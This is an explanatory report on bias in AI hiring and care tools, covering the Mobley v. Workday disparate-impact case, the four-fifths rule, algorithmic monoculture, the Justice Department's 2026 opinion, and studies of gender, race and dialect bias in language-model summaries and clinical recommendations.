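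Language models can also pass on a disadvantage when they write material for someone else to read, as ChatGPT did with the recommendation letters. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries from four models in *Bias in the Tails*. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same but the evaluative language shifted slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulation where another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, these shifts made the decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so a test of average hiring rates could miss the effect.

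Averages can also hide differences between real jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5 per cent of registered jobseekers and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women and men were shortlisted at different rates for some kinds of work. The ratio between their rates was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. Salary gaps also persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

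## Mobley v. Workday and the dispute over discrimination without intent

US law lets workers challenge a disadvantage that reaches them through their qualifications, which a name-swap test cannot detect. Since 1971, they have been able to sue over a neutral hiring rule because of its effects, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, tests whether workers can use this doctrine, called disparate impact, against a company that supplies hiring software to employers. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. In June 2026, while the case was under way, the Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional.

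### From Griggs to the 1991 Civil Rights Act

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black workers challenged their employer's use of a high school diploma requirement and a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

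The lower courts' finding was open to doubt. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. These details appear in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), in which the Justice Department disputes how far *Griggs* reaches.

In 1989 the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win. Most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were not White, while most employees in its other jobs were. The Court held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that this contrast was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. They also had to persuade the court that the practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed the second requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the first. A case now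 has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Before the 1991 Act, the Court decided a case about Alabama's height rule for prison guards, in which the alternative was to test strength directly.

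Algorithms could make the third step easier to argue, because a developer can train several models on the same data and compare them, as the hospital researchers did. If one hiring model worked as well as another but excluded fewer people from a disadvantaged group, a worker would have strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. But only someone with access to the model and its data can make this comparison.

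### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies have a rule of thumb for the first step. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted it with three other federal bodies in their 1978 guidelines. An investigator divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests a disparate impact. If an employer selects 40 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of White applicants, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the threshold.

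The difference must also be statistically significant, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. With ten applicants in each group, rates of 40 and 60 per cent mean four people against six, which could easily be chance. The same rates become significant at about 50 applicants per group.

The ratio can miss large differences in rejection rates. If an employer accepts 80 per cent of one group and 95 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.84, so the employer passes even though it rejects the first group four times as often. Ratios also multiply across the stages of hiring. Three rounds with a ratio of 0.85 each produce an overall ratio of 0.61, so a screening tool can pass on its own and still be part of a process that fails.

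Combining data from different jobs can hide a disparity completely. Suppose the employer selects 40 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of White applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. If equal numbers of Black and White applicants apply for each job, the combined selection rate is 50 per cent for both groups and the ratio is 1, although each job fails the test.

An employer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law, because it can still justify the practice at the second step. The 1978 guidelines cover only race, sex and ethnic group. Age discrimination falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that law in 2005.

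### Mobley's case against a software company

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that every one of them rejected him. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and it dismissed the complaint in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). In February 2023 he sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. Four other people over 40 joined him, each saying they had submitted hundreds of applications and received almost no interviews.

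A long run of rejections cannot prove discrimination by itself, since it doesn't show how younger applicants with similar qualifications did. It also gives little evidence of who was responsible. Mobley sued Workday, which supplied the software, and none of the employers, so he first had to explain how Workday could be liable for rejections from jobs it did not offer.

Mobley answered that Workday acts as the employers' agent. US employment discrimination law treats an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley argues that Workday's customers have handed over part of their hiring to its software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on this theory, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. Lin reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decision-making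 process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. The EEOC had supported Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The order covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations" (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Lin held that the main question, whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40, was the same for all of them. When Workday speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, she replied that allegations of widespread discrimination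 were no reason to withhold notice from those affected.

This order was a modest victory, because the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations at that stage and the only consequence was that the court would notify potential members. *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, gives 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining. More than 15,000 people joined by that date.

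Workday then lost several more procedural disputes. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday, though based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply to the case. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, Lin called this argument "odd" and said it would perversely expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world".

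In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to the case timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Whether applicants can bring such claims could still decide the age claim on a later appeal, because two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that the law's disparate-impact provision protects employees but not outside applicants.

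### What the software does and who decides

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and, in a second filing, asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings, which concern three features:

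- Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and from an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits an open position.
- Fetch finds people who applied in the past and presents them to recruiters.

Workday replies that it only supplies software and made none of the decisions at issue. It says each customer chooses whether to turn the features on and how to configure them, and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday adds that two different companies built the features and trained them on different data, so a court would have to examine each job separately to determine whether the software had acted as an agent.

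The plaintiffs rely partly on marketing from Workday's website, which offered to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". The plaintiffs also allege that another tool, which connects employers to tests of applicants, learns from a company's existing staff and so reproduces the kind of workforce it already has. A model trained on Alabama's old personnel files would have had the same problem. Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features.

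Lin had already rejected part of Workday's defence in 2025. A tool can influence a decision without making it, so someone with a "low" skills rating might count as having been denied a recommendation even if a recruiter sent the rejection. She left open whether someone with a "fair" or "good" rating would too. This framing is sensible because a recruiter with 2,000 applications may never open the ones at the bottom of the list. But how much recruiters relied on the ratings is a question of fact, and the answer could differ greatly between employers.

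There is little evidence on that question. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. In the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 of the employers had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This weakens the inference that the software caused the rejections, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because both kinds of employer reject most applicants. A more useful comparison would be between the success rates of older and younger applicants at each kind of employer.

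Nobody has made that comparison, because the data Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Graduation dates may help fill the gap. In an earlier age case against Google, the court told the parties to work out how to use them to identify older applicants, much as the tax researchers estimated race from names and addresses.

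Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants could still sue individually, but a disparity visible across thousands of applications may be impossible to prove from one person's applications.

### When one vendor screens for many employers

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Unlike a biased recruiter at one company, a biased screening tool could affect the same people wherever they apply. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that a monoculture can make employers' decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than whatever each employer would have used alone.

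Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same three employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the decisions are independent, 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 125 people, are rejected by all three. If the employers use the same model with the same threshold, 500 are rejected by all three. Each employer rejects 500 people in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would not reveal the difference.

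Bommasani and colleagues provide the first large study of how this works in practice. Their data came from pymetrics, a vendor that Mobley's complaint also names, and covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database, and then recommended applicants who played like the employees. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers were very unlikely to consider those further.

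Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendation. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would have been rejected every time. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for this and still found significantly more applicants rejected for every position than chance would produce. The models usually differed, but they used the same stored game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect a person's applications for most of a year.

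The researchers also simulated having 495 models assess 939 of the applicants. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply to only a small part of the market. When the simulation limited them to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 per cent. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

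It is less clear how much of this the shared vendor caused. Independent employers would also often reject the same people if those people were poorly qualified, and the researchers had no separate measure of ability. As a check, they examined Kline, Rose and Walters's correspondence audit, where blanket rejections were about as common as expected by chance. But the economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be similarly attractive, so there were few weak candidates for every employer to reject. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the vendor's effect.

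*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a different objection. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by one employer may also still be hired by another, because the highest-ranked candidates take jobs elsewhere and leave places open. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but a weaker one to the complaint of an applicant whom a shared model has wrongly marked down, who gets fewer independent chances to have the mistake corrected.

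The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, so the findings on race do not depend on applicants' ability in the same way. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When each position was tested separately, 10.6 per cent of the models failed the test for Black applicants, and the positions using those models received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of the models failed. The vendor had tried to remove such disparities from each model before using it.

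These figures may understate the problem, since only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race and the researchers had to leave out positions where too few did. They do not show that any employer broke the law, because the researchers could not test whether the models were job-related or whether a fairer model would have worked equally well. They also provide no direct evidence about Workday's own features, which compare applications with job postings and do not use games.

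### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

Until recently, federal agencies encouraged claims like Mobley's. Several warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that automated systems could discriminate unlawfully because of historical bias in their data. The EEOC had also published advice on how hiring software could cause a disparate impact.

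In February 2026 the EEOC's new chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the Title VII rules on disparate impact were constitutional as the commission applied them. The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, answered on 9 June that they were not. It argued that the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race or pressuring others to do so. It also argued that nearly every hiring rule affects some group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit will watch the racial results and adjust their decisions to improve them.

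Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The four-fifths rule can tempt employers to do something similar. An employer that selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White ones could reach the required ratio by choosing eight more Black applicants because of their race.

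Disparate-impact law doesn't require that response, and the 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. The employer could instead replace the rule for everyone, but the Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That reasoning could count against developers who choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models because it is less discriminatory, even though the third step of the 1991 Act penalises an employer for refusing to make that choice.

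The opinion does not conclude that Title VII itself must fall. It interprets disparate impact as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and limits it in three ways:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related.
- The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
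- The worker must also identify an alternative that has less impact and is equally effective, taking cost into account.

The first limit is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion lists high school graduation as a presumptively job-related requirement, but it is one of the two requirements the Court struck down in that case. The Office replies that Duke Power's history created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is true, but it was not the Court's reason. The Court accepted that intent had not been proven and held that the requirements were unlawful even without it. Congress later wrote "business necessity" into the statute, which most people would take to mean a stricter standard than "reasonable."

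The change would greatly affect AI systems. A model that learns from an employer's current staff can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and the developer can usually give a plausible reason why the model's features relate to the job. That would normally be enough under the opinion's test. The second limit also excludes much of what Bohren and colleagues call systemic discrimination. In its rules on affirmative action, the EEOC had told employers to consider the effects of discrimination "by other persons or institutions", advice that the opinion specifically condemns.

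Supporters and critics both see the opinion as an attempt to change the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reads it as a call for the Supreme Court to "update" *Griggs*, as the Court had recently done with its older test for voting rights cases. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* objects that employers often block qualified workers with criteria unrelated to the job, and cites AI résumé reviews as one example. Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC's document of the same title (2026) maintains that employers must still address practices that cause unjustified disparities.

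### What the opinion changes for applicants

The DOJ opinion does not bind the courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). It also does not amend Title VII or abolish private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An applicant can still bring a disparate-impact case, and a judge can still follow *Griggs* as courts have understood it for decades.

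The opinion's immediate effect is on enforcement. The EEOC had already been moving away from disparate-impact cases, and the law firm Jackson Lewis thinks the opinion reinforces that shift. CBS News expects complaints to the commission to have a harder time succeeding. That leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits, in which applicants have to pay for experts and fight for access to the vendor's data, as Mobley's lawyers have had to do.

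In Mobley's case, the opinion has little bearing on the age collective. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age claims because age distinctions receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. The disability claims also rest on a different statute. The opinion poses a greater risk to the proposed race and sex classes. If Lin or a higher court adopted the opinion's reading, Workday could argue that comparing an applicant's skills with a job posting is plainly related to the job, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that another tool works just as well.

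### State and city laws

Some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending against discrimination claims by blaming AI software, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any US state.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias. The auditor calculates ratios like those in the four-fifths rule. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but Mills reports that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

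Compliance is also hard to check, because employers have discretion over whether the law covers their tools. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that calls the result "null compliance". When an employer publishes no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or decided that the law doesn't apply.

Even an employer that complies may learn little from the audit. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from many employers, and its worked example appears to combine that data in a single calculation. An audit of pymetrics done this way would have reported the ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed the positions that failed. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators calculate the ratio for each position, as the federal guidelines have required since 1978.

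## Language models that summarise records of care and need

A language model that only rewrites a person's record can still affect the support that person receives. Social workers in England write long notes about the older people they assess. A model can shorten these notes, and the manager who decides how quickly to act and how much support to provide may read only the summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, found that one widely available model described women's health problems less fully and less directly than men's, even when the notes differed only in gender.

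Councils have good reasons to use such tools. A person's records can span decades, and Rickman cites cases of avoidable harm in which workers were unaware of important details in them. Social workers spend only about a fifth of their week with the people they support, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). Some tools also record conversations and draft the notes, and 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Lepone (2025) reported that more than half of England's councils used language models in social work.

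### Rickman's 617 pairs of case notes

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, began with the records of 3,046 older people who received care from a London council. Social workers wrote the notes between 2010 and 2020 in response to a request for a "pen portrait" of the person's needs. Rickman kept notes of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would not make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Rickman then used Meta's Llama 3 model to correct the spelling and produce a second version of each note with the gender changed. Discarding pairs whose sentences no longer matched left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

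Four models summarised both versions at six different length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma date from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART from 2019. The test relies on a standard called counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing only a person's gender would not change the output:

P(summary | notes, woman) = P(summary | notes, man)

The models choose words partly at random, so even a fair model will sometimes describe a man and a woman differently. But over hundreds of notes, these differences should not consistently favour one gender. Rickman looked for consistent differences in tone, themes and individual words. The table shows how often summaries from the two newer models used terms from each theme.

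| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5 per cent more physical health terms and 8 per cent more mental health terms for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, so a model can summarise these notes without this bias.

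Gemma's summaries for men and women differed more in wording than in themes. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 and 276 times, and "complex" 167 and 105 times. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in women's summaries and 2,726 times in men's, because Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document and a man's by describing the person.

Two programs that rate the tone of sentences both scored Gemma's summaries as more positive for women than for men. Councils allocate care by need, so a more positive summary could reduce the support a woman receives, although the same tone would help her in a job reference. The differences were small, at 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1, and the two programs' ratings were almost unrelated, so the word counts are better evidence than the tone scores.

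The older models showed smaller and less consistent differences. In one pair, BART added a sentence saying that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which it left out for the man. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. These counts are too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence a care professional.

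Rickman repeated the test on about 400 synthetic notes, and the findings on Gemma and Llama 3 remained the same. But the real notes came from one council, and both models are now old. Google replied that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. The hiring test by Gao and colleagues found almost no gender gap in a fourth-generation Gemma model, though a yes-or-no answer about an interview is little evidence of what a summary would omit. Llama 3's good result also doesn't show that it is unbiased on every task, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content.

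### How a phrase could change an allocation

In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager with one free place for home visits could reasonably give it to the man, because his summary lists three reasons to act while hers suggests that she is coping.

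In another pair, the man had gone to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". A manager who reads that the man had delirium, a state of sudden confusion, might ask whether he is safe alone at night, but the woman's summary would not prompt that question.

Gemma seems to have left out facts about women more than it invented facts about men. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a summary used a term that was absent from the original notes. Eleven of those cases were about women.

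Small omissions matter most near a threshold. Suppose a council offers an early visit to anyone whose summary lists at least three serious health problems. Among 100 men and 100 women with matching notes, 20 of each have four problems and 30 have exactly three. If the model omits one problem from a tenth of the women's summaries and none from the men's, 50 men qualify but only 47 women do. Each of the three women who lose a visit because of the omission has the same notes as a man who gets one.

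Gemma's behaviour is direct discrimination, because its output changed when only the person's gender did. But women could be disadvantaged even if nobody at the council treats them differently. If the manager responds in the same way to identical summaries, the disadvantage at that stage is systemic, as it was for the women with weaker recommendation letters in the hiring experiment. The council's practice of deciding from written summaries could turn a difference in wording into a difference in support.

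Swapping the gender also cannot reveal bias in the original notes. *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 article on evaluating AI documentation, cites research showing that clinicians' notes use stigmatising terms more often for minority patients. If social workers tend to write that women are coping, both versions of a note will contain that description, and a model that passes Rickman's test will repeat it.

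Rickman did not observe any decisions about care. An in-person assessment should correct some first impressions, but Rickman thinks expecting it to correct them all would be optimistic. A more direct test would be to give managers either the men's or the women's summaries at random and ask how many hours of care they would approve.

### Emergency patients with different labels

Other researchers have tested how models' recommendations change with a patient's background. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest of these tests in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income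 patients, and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that labels such as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ made all nine models more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often than clinically indicated, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). *AI health literacy* gives the same ratio, but relative to other groups rather than to what was clinically indicated. Extra attention can help a patient, but an unnecessary psychiatric referral can delay the right treatment and leave a misleading entry in the record.

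Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with the same number of labels and found no improvement on GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41 to 73 per cent of cases for comparable groups.

The best evidence against such bias concerns pain management. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this main study showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings were very small, but the evidence on opioids was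 less precise, and a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

Young and Matthews also explain why some audits may exaggerate bias. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and they cite research in which one clinical system did so in 8.7 per cent of repeated pairs. If changing a patient's gender alters 9 per cent of answers, the gender may therefore have had almost no effect. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes a related check that replaces a name with another from the same gender and racial group. Rickman's word counts are less vulnerable because random changes should affect men's and women's summaries about equally.

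The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Some of the largest effects that Omar and colleagues found involved sexual orientation, gender identity and income, which Young and Matthews did not vary. Rating pain is also a different task from making a psychiatric referral. The effects depend on the model too. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a 2026 study of dental X-rays, Claude gave Black patients worse prognoses, while GPT-5.4's prognoses did not vary by race.

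### Dialect as a sign of race

A record can reveal a person's group without stating it, particularly if it quotes or transcribes what they said. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, asked language models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more positive descriptions. Training with human feedback did not remove the prejudice against the dialect and could widen the gap between how the models judged its speakers and how they described African Americans when asked directly.

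The problem persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated text in African American English as less professional in tone and its writers as less educated and less employable, and the difference in employability was significant for 14 models. Ratings of professional tone may partly reflect conventions about formal writing, but those conventions give no reason to consider the writer less educated.

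These experiments did not involve care records, but they suggest that removing names and stated race from a transcript would not be enough to prevent bias. Transcription can add a separate problem. Research cited in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* found that earlier speech recognition systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers.

Evidence from live use is more reassuring but limited. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a 2026 study of a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but the summaries were worse when patients switched between languages. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that most published evaluations have covered mainly English speakers in straightforward appointments. Such evaluations are likely to miss this problem.

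### Whether staff notice

Councils rely on social workers to check what the tools write. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, and one of its researchers described the results in a 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers checked every line and saved no time, while others spent about two minutes looking for obvious errors. One caught a false report of suicidal thoughts before it entered the official record. Nobody admitted to missing errors in their own records, but some had seen possible errors in colleagues' work.

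Biased emphasis is harder to catch than an invented fact. A social worker who was at the meeting knows whether anyone mentioned suicide. But she sees only one version of the summary, so she cannot tell how the model would have described a man with the same needs. A manager who was not at the meeting is even less likely to notice the bias. Parker, who works at the institute, makes a similar point about low-level but persistent gender bias. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns of the same risk in policing, where reviewers might overlook gendered assumptions in a witness statement drafted by a model.

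Reviewers also have to notice what a summary leaves out, because models can be poor judges of what matters. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) studied records from a large Canadian child welfare agency. Language models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes concerned the family's welfare goals, especially in complex cases.

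None of these studies measured how often staff correct a biased summary, or whether an uncorrected one changes the support someone receives. Councils have mostly evaluated the tools by how much time they save. Outcomes will be hard to study because staff often choose whether to use a tool, and the cases they use it for may differ from the ones they don't. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared more than 20,000 visit notes but could not rule out that this kind of selection explained its results.

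### The same models across public services

Tools for different public services increasingly rely on foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and adapt to many tasks. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists British government projects for transcribing or summarising notes in the justice system, hospital discharge and local councils. If several services use the same model, the same patterns of wording could appear in a person's hospital and council records. If a discharge summary understates a woman's needs, a later summary based on it might understate them further.

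This resembles the problem of one vendor screening applicants for many employers, but here the shared model may be built into products with different names. An update to the model could also improve or worsen the wording of many organisations' records at once.

Councils could test a tool for bias before buying it, since Rickman has published the code. Rickman also wants regulators to require bias measurement for language models in long-term care. Parker writes that councils currently have no detailed information on how competing tools compare for bias or accuracy. British rules treat transcription tools in healthcare as medical devices, but social workers have little equivalent guidance. They remain responsible for whatever enters the record.
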